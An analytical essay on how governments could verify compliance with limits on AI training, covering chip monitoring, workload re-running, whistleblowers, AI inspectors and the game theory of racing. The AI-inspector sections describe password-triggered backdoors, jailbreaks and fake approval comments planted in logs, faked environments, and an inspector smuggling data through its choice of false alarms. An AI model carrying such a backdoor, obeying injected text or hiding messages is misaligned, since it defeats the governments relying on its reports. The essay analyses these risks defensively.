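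The inspectors could also slow the connections between groups of chips instead of studying the traffic. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. At one gigabit per second, a 200-gigabyte exchange takes 27 minutes, and a training run may need tens of thousands of them, while answers to customers still get through easily. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology and no inspection of anyone's code. The method becomes less reliable as developers learn to train with less communication. Also, one group of 128 chips, at the processing speed in the example, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP on its own in about seven and a half months, so the method is better suited to a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP than to MIRI's.

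Meters by themselves are weaker, because a state that wants to cheat can disguise training as other work. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could classify work from power use alone. Taps require both sides to trust the device that analyses the copied traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses this problem by taking fingerprints, short codes that change if the data changes, of everything that enters and leaves a cluster.

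A chip can in principle provide the evidence itself by keeping a signed log of the programs it has run. Some of the technology already exists because it helps protect against hackers. Secure boot lets a chip start only approved software, and Confidential Computing shields a program and its data from the machine's owner. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect on-chip logs to eventually give the clearest view of any method, but think a state could probably get round them for now. The company that designed or made the chip might have built in a back door, and a Chinese inspector has little reason to trust an American chip's log of what an American company did with it.

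One option is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which puts a secure processor beside the AI chip in a sealed case. The device can compare the chip's memory with the work the operator has declared, and destroy the chip if somebody opens the case. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

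### Re-running samples of the work

The most direct check is to do some of the computing again. The operator declares every job and stores fingerprints of its code, its data and the intermediate versions of the model. The verifier picks short stretches at random, repeats them and compares the results. If 1% of the declared stretches are false, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them with probability

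1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

So the computers that do the checking can be far fewer than the computers under inspection.

Both sides have to trust the computers that run the check. An operator won't send its model to a rival, and the rival won't believe a match reported by the operator's own machines. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a mutually verified data centre. Both sides would examine its hardware and software until each is satisfied that the other can neither steal the data nor falsify the result. The scheme also includes purpose-built verification devices in the ordinary data centres. Baker and colleagues propose something similar, called trusted clusters. They list building one as an unsolved task, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

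Even with such a facility, an operator has some opportunity to cheat. Two chips doing the same calculation can produce slightly different results, for instance because they add numbers in a different order, so the verifier has to accept results that nearly match. An operator might also write code and data that pass the comparison but hide the job's purpose.

Re-running also covers only the jobs that the operator has declared. To rule out undeclared jobs, inspectors have to add up all the verified work and show that too little computing time remains for a violation. A cluster of 10,000 chips can do about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. The 10²⁶ run wouldn't fit, because it would occupy the whole cluster for 290 days. But a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use only 3% of the cluster's 90-day capacity, so the accounts would have to be accurate to better than 3%. If the operator could divide that run among ten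 such clusters, the accounts for each would have to be accurate to better than 0.3%.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

Someone working on a secret project can reveal what the instruments miss, such as a hidden site or a false declaration. The MIRI draft would cancel secrecy agreements that stop people from reporting violations and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 research staff, and they cite a common belief that only some hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. Governments could keep track of many people in a group this small.

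Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. If 200 people know about a project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. The real figures are probably lower, because a state can choose its staff for loyalty and frighten them all at once. MIRI's researchers reply that governments would sign a treaty limiting AI training only if many people already feared AI, so some of the staff would fear it too. That seems right for a company, but less so for a military unit that screens its recruits.

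These methods need no new technology, which is a large advantage over everything in the previous two sections. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) points out that whistleblower programmes have already exposed misconduct in other sensitive industries.

### How soon could governments rely on these checks?

Harack and colleagues give the most definite timetable, judging that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions: that training across many small sites works almost as well as training at one, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty has to cover secret military uses without exposing them.

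The MIRI team is much more optimistic about the present. They believe their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it now, even though they expect secure on-chip monitoring to take another two to five years. Scher and Thiergart fall in between. They write that most verification methods need years of research, but that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so countries could probably verify many agreements even at short notice.

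These positions are closer than they look. Aaron Scher is an author of all three reports, although Harack and colleagues don't all endorse every claim in theirs. The positions differ mostly in what states would have to tolerate. Inspectors who live on site and may order chips switched off don't need a sophisticated way to recognise training, because anyone can check that a chip has no power. Harack and colleagues want methods that a government could accept for its most secret work. A treaty that relies on switching chips off could start earlier, but each doubtful case would cost the chips' owner money, which gives governments a reason not to sign.

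Baker and colleagues think in layers and not in years. They count six:

- security features in the chips
- network taps
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews
- national intelligence

Each of these six methods, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so a violator would have to evade all of them. The three that depend on people could give some assurance with little preparation, but a state could probably evade the three technical ones until research has made substantial progress. The paper deals with violations that use thousands of chips for several months, so a run on 290 chips is outside its scope.

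Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other checks do. They think governments could control the chips they know about, if necessary by shutting facilities down, and could track new ones. They find that existing proposals pay less attention to searching for hidden chips than to monitoring declared sites. Their argument is persuasive for a limit as low as MIRI's, because re-running jobs and sealing chips do nothing about a cluster that nobody has found. The argument gets stronger as better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs.

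Nearly all of this work comes from Western institutions, which is a drawback for methods that China would have to trust. But *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) was written by American, Chinese and European researchers. They divide verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. Judging by the names, inspections and interviews belong to oversight, re-running samples to proof, and taps and secure chips to infrastructure. The researchers describe the mechanisms as varying in maturity and call for more research and testing with the authorities and companies that would be subject to them. They aim to turn shared safety commitments into claims that the other side can check, which is a more modest task than MIRI's.

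If governments seriously committed to a training limit near 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors, chip counts and satellites could make violations risky, though not impossible, within a year or two. For a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, governments would depend mainly on how completely they had traced old chips and on people willing to report violations. No government has tried the whole system, so both judgements rest on analysis and a few small tests.

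### What is in place in late 2026?

Governments have adopted parts of this for other purposes. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries, which gives it a reason to find out where the chips go. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ways to check where exported chips are, who has them and whether anyone uses them for forbidden purposes. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the American controls, could carry out these checks, as could exporters or accredited auditors. Avellar and Grunewald proposed the measures in September 2026 and said they would take about a year to implement.

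Existing rules for AI developers rely on what the companies report about themselves. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's scientific advisers, describes rules in the European Union, the United States and China under which developers document and report what their systems can do. The advisers add that such reports can't replace checks by outsiders. The EU's AI Act also protects people who report violations of it. Nvidia's chips offer Confidential Computing, but customers use it to protect their data, not to prove anything to a foreign government.

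## What can AI add to inspection, and what does it put at risk?

Nearly every way of checking compliance with a limit on AI training requires a government to let a rival look at something it would rather hide. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this kind of exposure is why arms control is so rare. A state wants to see enough to know whether the other side is keeping the deal, but seeing that much may also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026) applies their account to AI and argues that better technology could make the problem worse.

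Suppose the United States needs six kinds of record from a Chinese data centre to be confident that nobody there has trained a forbidden model, but China will hand over only four. They can't agree, even if China is honest and both governments want a deal.

In Coe and Vaynman's account, the problem is worst when outsiders can't see enough for themselves and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work go on side by side. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missiles with biological weapons to show how much the technology matters. A missile silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise, so satellites can count silos without anyone's permission. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, so it has what they call low distinguishability. Biotechnology is also deeply integrated into ordinary industry, and the plant around a fermenter may be full of commercial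 secrets unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of inspections, although Daley adds that disputes over biodefence and export controls helped cause the talks on one to fail.

An AI cluster is hard to hide, like a missile silo, because it needs a lot of power and cooling. But its purpose is hard to determine, as with a fermenter, because the same chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and the armed forces. An inspector checking only whether one training run stayed below a limit could also learn how fast the country can mobilise its chips and where the bottlenecks are.

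### Letting a machine read the secrets

An AI inspector is attractive because it could read all ten kinds of record and report almost nothing. The host can erase the program, whereas a human inspector remembers what she saw, and her government will ask her about it.

The two governments could use an AI inspector that answers only "kept", "broken" or "unclear". They would agree on a question, such as whether a cluster did any undeclared training in March, and load a model they have both examined into a sealed computer in the host's building. The host would copy in its code and logs, and the AI would read them, request any files that seem to be missing and send out its one-word verdict. The host would then destroy the storage.

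Cryptographers can already do something similar for simple questions. An April 2026 article in Lawfare explains that one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the right program ran on the right data, while showing only the result. This works for a question like "does the total exceed 10²⁴ FLOP?" but not for one like "is this code really a disguised training run?", because nobody can write a short program that answers the second. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes using a language model for questions of the second kind. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, the shielded part of a processor on which Confidential Computing relies, and examines a private collection of files on the verifier's behalf. In one version, it sends harder problems to a commercial model elsewhere. The verifier still can't see the files, but the company that runs the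 outside model sees parts of them, which rival governments would hardly accept.

Two organisations could also hire an AI auditor together, as Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests. The auditor would report its answers to the agreed questions, how good its access was, and whether anyone seemed to be misleading it. Both sides would get the report, and the auditor's servers would delete the data. Forethought considers this technologically difficult because the most useful applications need very high reliability. It suggests starting with legal and financial audits.

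The broader idea behind these schemes is structured transparency, a term that Forethought takes from the engineer Eric Drexler. His *Security without dystopia* (2024) describes controls on the flow of information, including redaction, filters on which questions the verifier may ask, limits on how often it may ask them, and AI systems that search for agreed signs of danger. Drexler offers these controls both as an alternative to mass surveillance at home and as a way for states to reassure one another. The limit on frequency matters because repeated questions can reveal a precise figure. If a verifier already knows the size of a training run to within a factor of two, and may ask "was it above this number?" as often as it likes, it can halve the range each time. After ten questions it knows the size to about 0.1%.

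Scher and Thiergart suggest several jobs for AI systems in a treaty. One is an "evaluations bot" that two countries would build together to test each other's models for dangerous abilities. Testing a model may require running repeated experiments on it and even retraining it, with direct access to its parameters, and it may be hard to trust a foreign government's employees with that. Another job is reviewing code for violations without leaking it. Scher and Thiergart rate AI work on secret data as moderately feasible, with one to four years of development.

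Scher and Thiergart also propose a filter on the inputs and outputs of finished models, which they expect to add less than 10% to the cost of running them. Country X writes the filter and country Y has to run it. Y can check that the filter sends back only "permitted" or "not permitted", but X hides how the filter decides so that Y can't design its work to evade it. Y's guarantee is therefore narrow, because it has to run the filter on its most sensitive work without knowing what the filter looks for.

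AI can also help where no secrets are involved, by doing more work than a human staff could. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, separate methods that need the other country's permission from "national technical means", which need little or none. An AI could search trade records, electricity records and satellite pictures for undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues would add documents from data centre suppliers and social media posts about unexplained building sites, and would also have inspectors check a data centre's design for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Scher and Thiergart suggest that AI could watch camera video from data centres, and that drones from several countries could follow chips in transit.

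Meters are less reliable when work is disguised, and automated analysis doesn't solve this problem. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) warns that programs that classify jobs from a chip's own measurements also lose accuracy on disguised work, and that some schemes depend on tamper-resistant monitoring software that doesn't exist yet.

### What each side has to know about the inspector

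The host mainly fears that the AI inspector will leak secrets, while the other government worries more that the host has rigged or fooled it. Both governments have to trust the same software, and some of the checks they need are much further developed than others.

The easiest part is confirming that the right model is running. Each side computes a fingerprint of the parameters it has examined, and the sealed machine signs a statement giving the fingerprint of the parameters it has loaded. Scher and Thiergart think engineers know how to do this in principle, but a determined state might forge this statement, like any other that a chip signs. When they wrote in 2024, Nvidia's Confidential Computing worked on only one chip at a time, and Nvidia had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a MIRI working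 paper, describes a system meant to let governments fit verification to existing data centres quickly. The system does not need mutually trusted chips. It relies on repeating each computation, cross-checking the results and physically guarding the equipment.

Both sides will also want to know how the AI inspector was trained. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a certificate in the form of a log that the trainer can add to but not rewrite. Anyone can use the log to check whether a particular text was in the training data. The full set of checks requires access to both the data and the model. That would be a lot to ask of a company, but two governments that built an inspector together could give each other that access.

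Nobody can yet predict how a model will behave in every case, even with knowledge of the data and the parameters. Scher and Thiergart point out that a developer can train a model to drop its rules when it reads a certain password. An AI inspector with such a backdoor could pass every test and then answer "kept" whenever the password appeared in a log. A password of twelve random letters and digits has about 5 × 10¹⁸ possibilities, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 150,000 years.

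Leaks are just as hard to rule out. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) distinguishes finding one prompt that makes a model leak from certifying that the chance of a leak stays below some bound for every prompt in an agreed range. A treaty needs the certification. According to *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a privacy audit can refute a guarantee by finding an attack that beats it, but can't prove the guarantee, since a better attack may always exist. The same paper warns that a signed statement from the hardware is evidence that a certain program ran, but not that the program protected the right things.

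Two separately built inspectors would help with part of this. If an American inspector and a Chinese one both read the logs, and an alarm from either counts, a backdoor in the Chinese inspector can't hide a violation from the American one. But this doesn't prevent leaks, because an American program would then be reading Beijing's secrets.

Even an honest AI inspector might be manipulated, because the host supplies everything it reads. The host might write in a code comment that the treaty office has already approved the job, or include a jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model to ignore its instructions. Scher and Thiergart thought that researchers could make the models of 2024 resistant to jailbreaks within a few years with substantial effort, but they didn't expect this to happen, because attention keeps moving to newer models. They added that a model capable enough for a given task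 may not be trustworthy enough for it.

The host could go further and fake the AI's whole environment, with invented logs and a false claim that the computer is sealed. Forethought suggests building prototypes that try to detect such fakes. It isn't clear that current models are good at this. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) measured how much confidential information ten models disclosed when they were only told that their environment was secure, and when they were also shown valid evidence of it. Adding the evidence more than doubled what Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed, while three of the ten models disclosed less. GPT-5.2 responded about as strongly to the claim alone as to the evidence, which is a weakness in an inspector that hosts will try to deceive.

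The last worry is that the inspector's report could leak secrets. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) had language models write stories while keeping a secret. Claude Opus 4.6, told not to reveal the word "lighthouse", wrote about an old man tending a great lens above the Atlantic. In one set of tests, the stories were used to guess which of two possible secrets the model was keeping. The guesses were right 70% to 79% of the time for four models, compared with 50% by chance. Stories are much less constrained than most output, but the result is a reason to prefer a one-word verdict to the fuller report that Forethought has in mind. The drawback is that a single word doesn't give the other government the reasons it may want before it accuses anyone.

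### One violation among 10,000 jobs

Assume that all of this works and both governments trust the inspector. It will still make mistakes. Say it checks 10,000 computing jobs, exactly one of which is a violation, and that it catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of honest jobs. Then

expected false alarms = 0.01 × 9,999 ≈ 100

expected true alarms = 0.95 × 1 = 0.95.

The chance that an alarm is real is 0.95 ÷ 100.94, or a little under 1%, which is too low to support sanctions. For half of all alarms to be real, the inspector would have to flag only about one honest job in 10,500.

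So the alarms need a second check. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, about one false alarm remains, and the violation has a 90% chance of still being on the list. A third such check reduces the chance of any false alarm to one in a hundred, but it also reduces the chance that the violation is still on the list to 86%. The inspectors then miss one violation in seven, compared with one in twenty after a single check.

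The calculation depends on the checks failing for different reasons, and similar instruments tend to fail together. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested a monitor that recognises jobs from the electric current a chip draws. Hidden training, honest training and work unrelated to AI all got nearly the same score, between 0.66 and 0.71, so a second reading of the current would not separate them. Honest operators also set off the monitor, and a declared job could keep it in alarm almost continuously if its reference data lacked that kind of job. The paper notes that a treaty could require operators to declare every job, which would make any surprise a breach of the rules, but an operator may still have departed from its declaration by mistake or for a good reason.

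It would be sensible to ask the operator for an explanation first, then re-run part of the job, and send inspectors only if doubts remain. With 10,000 jobs a month, there would be about 1,200 alarms a year. If every alarm required two inspectors to visit for three days, the agency would need 36 inspectors who did nothing else. For comparison, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which studies arms control at Uppsala University. A serious agency could manage that many alarms, provided that the operator's explanation resolved most of them.

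Follow-up is a harder problem because it undoes the secrecy. A person has to look at the flagged jobs, and nearly all of them are honest work that the inspector was supposed to protect. Scher and Thiergart call this human check critical and admit that governments may struggle to do it without leaks. They suggest a multinational committee working on computers with no outside connection, but its members could still remember what they saw and tell their employers, as any other inspectors could.

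False alarms also give a dishonest inspector a way to smuggle information out. An inspector that flags 100 jobs out of 10,000 has so many possible lists to choose from that its choice can carry about 800 bits, enough for three standard encryption keys. The list would look like ordinary errors to an outsider. If the inspector reported only how many jobs it had flagged, the report could carry about 13 bits, but then nobody would know which jobs to follow up.

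Designers can reduce the number of false alarms where a violation consists of many small acts. Scher and Thiergart make this point about their filter for finished models. Suppose a forbidden project needs 1,000 questions to a model, and the filter is so cautious that it catches only 1% of forbidden questions. If the misses are independent, the chance that it catches at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%.

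They can therefore tolerate a filter that misses a lot, so they can set it to flag very few honest questions. They have much less room to do this with a single disguised training run, because a disguise that works on the first day will probably work on the hundredth.

### Why a better monitor can make agreement harder

Daley agrees with optimists that AI can ease Coe and Vaynman's problem by getting more evidence out of less access, but he argues that the same analysis also extracts more secrets from the same data. Even if each report contains only the statement "this cluster kept the rules", a series of them may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of broken chips show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and published papers, they may also reveal when the next model is due. *Privacy Foundations* similarly warns that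 on shared scientific computers, the timing of jobs reveals a research strategy even if nobody can read the data. The other side can also store whatever it collects and analyse it years later with better systems, so a cautious government has to assume that any secrets in the data it hands over today will eventually be found.

In the example of the ten records, better analysis might reduce the number that Washington needs from six to five. But if it also leads Beijing to believe that each record reveals more than it had thought, Beijing might offer two instead of four. The gap between what Washington needs and what Beijing offers would then grow from two records to three, even though monitoring had improved.

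Daley thinks the fear of spying reinforces itself. A government that fears spying restricts inspectors' access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying.

His remedy is "filterability", which means that the evidence of compliance should be technically separable from everything else, and that the inspected side should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent work on minimal disclosure, which offers a way to measure and reduce leaks in six bounded verification tasks. He cautions that success on six tasks doesn't establish that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state, which he calls conjecture. The difference matters because a real agreement would produce thousands of answers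 from many tasks, and a rival could combine them.

Daley gives no case in which better monitoring caused a deal to fail, so the loop is only a plausible mechanism. A sealed inspector would also weaken the loop. If the analysis happens inside the host's building and only a one-word verdict leaves, a more capable inspector can get more evidence from the records without revealing more of them to the rival. The loop still applies to whatever leaves the building, including the timing of the verdicts, and to what intelligence agencies gather themselves, which no treaty filter covers. The argument is therefore strongest against plans that send large amounts of power and usage data abroad for AI to analyse, and weaker against plans that keep the data at home, provided the host trusts the seal.

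### Three inspections or seven

Even with better instruments, a government has to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

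No seismologist could have supplied the right number of inspections, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose there were 100 unexplained tremors a year, one of which was a secret test, and inspectors picked sites at random. Three visits a year would give them a 3% chance of finding that year's test, and seven would give them a 7% chance. Over ten years of cheating, the chance of catching at least one test would be 26% with three visits a year and 52% with seven. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious sites. But deciding whether a 26% risk of exposure would deter Khrushchev, and whether the extra visits were worth the additional chance for espionage, required political judgment.

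Nancy Gallagher, the historian Daley relies on for this dispute, finds that politicians also used real scientific uncertainty. A country can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large enough underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy and called any remaining chance of cheating unacceptable. Supporters stressed the difficulty of digging the cavity unnoticed and the consequences of getting caught. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard of proof followed from the science.

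Daley expects the same fight over AI. Negotiators would have to settle how large a secret training run the system must detect, how quickly and with what probability, and how to add up the parts of a run that a company has split across several countries. Some objections would expose real faults, but others would be attempts to block the agreement, presented as engineering requirements, and it is always easy to describe another way to cheat. His example is a modest deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance without limiting them. Even this depends on both countries wanting to avoid surprises, and a country that expects a short lead in AI to become permanent has no reason to warn its rival.

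Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) reach a similar view based on past treaties. They think deep access to AI systems and training data would be much harder to justify than the inspections in older agreements, and they expect oversight to stay selective. But they cite the Open Skies treaty, whose members let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory, as a sign that strong political pressure can produce more intrusive checks than usual.

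Daley suggests testing the methods jointly before governments commit to a position. Both sides would agree beforehand on a cheating strategy for each test, and independent teams would repeat the test. A trusted panel could keep the most sensitive methods secret and publish only the conclusions and how uncertain they are. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades on this kind of work for nuclear testing, and its ideas later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. For AI, Daley wants short rounds of testing, which laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists in each country could begin unofficially and in parallel.

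## Would shared forecasts and risk assessments bring rival states to agree?

Joint tests can show two governments how well a monitoring method works, but whether either government should want a limit on AI depends largely on how dangerous it thinks a race would be. If Washington puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% and Beijing at 1%, better monitoring won't give them the same reasons to accept a limit. Shared AI forecasts might narrow such gaps.

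### How good AI forecasters are

The Brier score is the usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the probability given and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, a continuing test in which people and language models forecast future events. In October 2025, FRI reported a score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events). If the trend continued, FRI expected models to catch up around November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028.

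Results from the forecasting website Metaculus in 2025 were similar. Its professional forecasters still beat the bots in a contest designed to compare them, but a system from the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in an open tournament that summer. By February 2026, Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) described AI systems as comparable to strong human forecasters. The best systems are probably at or near expert level on questions about events a few months ahead, where there is plenty of past data.

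Forethought describes how a forecasting service for governments might work. The service would turn a vague question into several precise ones, look up how often similar things have happened, search for recent information and give a probability with an explanation. "Will China overtake the United States in AI?" might become a question about which country's best model leads a named benchmark in December 2028. Rival governments could already disagree about which precise question to ask, since one may care about benchmarks and the other about the number of robots in factories.

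A more serious limitation is that AI catastrophe has no past frequency on which to base a forecast. Forethought concedes that language models often fail to detect when a question lies outside their experience, and that past frequencies help least with some of the most important questions. Scoring forecasts against outcomes helps very little here. If the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecast, and even a long period without a catastrophe is weak evidence. Suppose one system puts the annual risk at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. The chance of 50 years without a catastrophe is 95% if the first system is right and 61% if the second is right, so such a period would favour the first by only about 1.6 to 1.

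Negotiators also need a forecast of the chance of catastrophe if somebody races. If the states hold back, they never find out whether that forecast was right.

Rival states also cannot simply trust whoever predicts AI best in the short run. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. FRI found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and their views on long-term risk.

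### Why honest forecasters should agree

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people can't knowingly disagree about how likely an event is if they start with the same probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on evidence. "Knowingly" here means that their current estimates are common knowledge, so that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on. The result holds even if the evidence behind the estimates is private.

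Sharing forecasts can bring rivals to agree because each estimate reveals something about the evidence behind it. Say an American and a Chinese laboratory both start out believing there is a 20% chance that a planned kind of AI would escape control. Each runs a secret test that raises an alarm 80% of the time if the AI is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is safe. After an alarm, a laboratory's estimate rises to 50%, and after a quiet result it falls to about 6%. If the Americans announce 50% and the Chinese announce 6%, each can work out the other's result. The two results cancel, and both laboratories return to 20%. If both announce 50%, both should move to 80%, because each now knows of two alarms.

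This would be very useful for arms control, because the laboratories pool their evidence without showing each other any files. But the result depends on both laboratories starting from the same probability. If the Chinese laboratory had started at 1%, two alarms would raise its estimate only to 14%, while the Americans would be at 80%. They would know each other's evidence and still disagree. For an event without precedent, there is little evidence to bring the estimates together, so they depend mostly on the starting beliefs.

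The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tested whether people agree more about risk after sharing forecasts and arguments. In its 2022 tournament, 169 participants spent months forecasting and debating threats to humanity, but their views converged little. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. A second study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

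The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point. They were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years. The sceptics put the probability at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon the harm would come, which states would need to agree on to make a treaty.

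The participants were volunteers with no national position to defend, and weeks of discussion barely changed their views. AI could give officials better arguments and more patient explanations, but it's hard to see why these would change governments' views much more.

### Why states may not agree even when forecasters do

Governments also have reasons to mislead each other. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided peacefully. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 100. A would win a war 60% of the time, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both would prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70. Fearon gives two main reasons why they may still fail to agree on one.

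One obstacle to agreement is private information that a state has an incentive to misrepresent. A state may claim to be stronger than it is to get a better deal, and its rival knows this, so the rival discounts even true claims. With AI, the country that is behind has a reason to exaggerate the danger so that the other slows down, while the country that is ahead has a reason to hide its trouble controlling its own models. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that President Trump said in September 2026, "they want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". A president who hears warnings as attempts to slow his country down won't update on them as Aumann's theorem requires. A shared forecaster can help where it relies on facts that both sides can check, but it can't obtain the secrets that each side withholds.

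The other reason is a commitment problem, which better forecasts can make worse. Suppose both states accept a forecast that A's chance of winning a war will fall from 60% to 30% by next year. War now is worth 50 to A. Next year war would be worth 60 to B, so B would let A keep at most 40. B might promise to leave A with 50, but once B is stronger it has no reason to keep the promise. A may therefore attack now, even though both sides accept the same forecast. Similarly, a trusted forecast that China would overtake the United States in 18 months could give Washington a reason to race harder or to sabotage Chinese data centres. Forethought also warns that whoever can afford the best foresight could use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

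### A race with a risk of catastrophe

States don't have to agree on an exact probability, however. A simple game shows how much agreement they need. Two states each choose to race for superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 50. A state that races alone wins 100 and leaves the other with 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, worth 50 on average. But if anybody races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that leaves both states with −100 instead. The expected payoffs are, with A's first:

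| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | −100p, 100 − 200p |
| **A races** | 100 − 200p, −100p | 50 − 150p, 50 − 150p |

Racing against a rival that holds back is worth 100 − 200*p*, which exceeds the 50 each state gets when both hold back only if the risk *p* is below 25%. When *p* is 10%, racing alone is worth 80. Racing is also the better reply to a rival that races, so both states race and each gets 35 instead of 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and agreeing that the risk is 10% doesn't stop them from racing.

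With *p* at 40%, racing alone is worth only 20, so neither state wants to break a deal that the other is keeping. But if the rival races, holding back is worth −40 and racing is worth −10. Restraint is now stable if the states trust each other, and a race is stable if neither trusts the other. A forecast that raised both states' estimates from 10% to 40% would therefore leave them with an assurance problem, in which they would still need to trust each other to avoid a race.

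How much trust they need follows from the same payoffs. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is A's better choice when

q ≥ (1 − p) ÷ 3p.

| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 10% | no amount is enough |
| 25% | 100% |
| 30% | 78% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 75% | 11% |

The two states may also have different estimates of *p*. If A's estimate is 40% and B's is 10%, B races whatever A does. A can see this, so it races too, with an expected result of −10 by its own estimate. One state with a low enough estimate is enough to start the race, so their average estimate of 25% doesn't affect the outcome.

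Uncertainty about the other side's estimate can do the same damage. Suppose both governments privately put the risk at 30%, but each thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the other is confident enough to race regardless. Each can then be at most 75% sure that the other will hold back, and it needs to be 78% sure to hold back itself. Both race, although both are frightened enough to prefer a deal. If both governments publicly endorsed the same risk assessment, each would learn what the other already believed, which could fix the problem without changing either side's view of AI. Forethought mentions a similar common-knowledge effect for analysis that is open to everyone. This is the strongest argument for shared forecasting, provided that the endorsements are sincere.

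Verification reduces the trust that the states need. Let *d* be the chance that a state detects a breach early enough to join the race on equal terms. The condition becomes

q ≥ (1 − d)(1 − p) ÷ 3p.

With *p* at 30%, catching half of all breaches in time lowers the required trust from 78% to 39%. With *p* at 10%, no amount of trust is enough without monitoring, but catching 90% of breaches in time lowers the requirement to 30%. In this game, good monitoring can therefore make a deal possible between states that are only mildly worried, but without it, even very worried states that share a forecast may not reach a deal. This assumes the other state can catch up after it discovers the breach, which may not be true if the cheater has a long head start.

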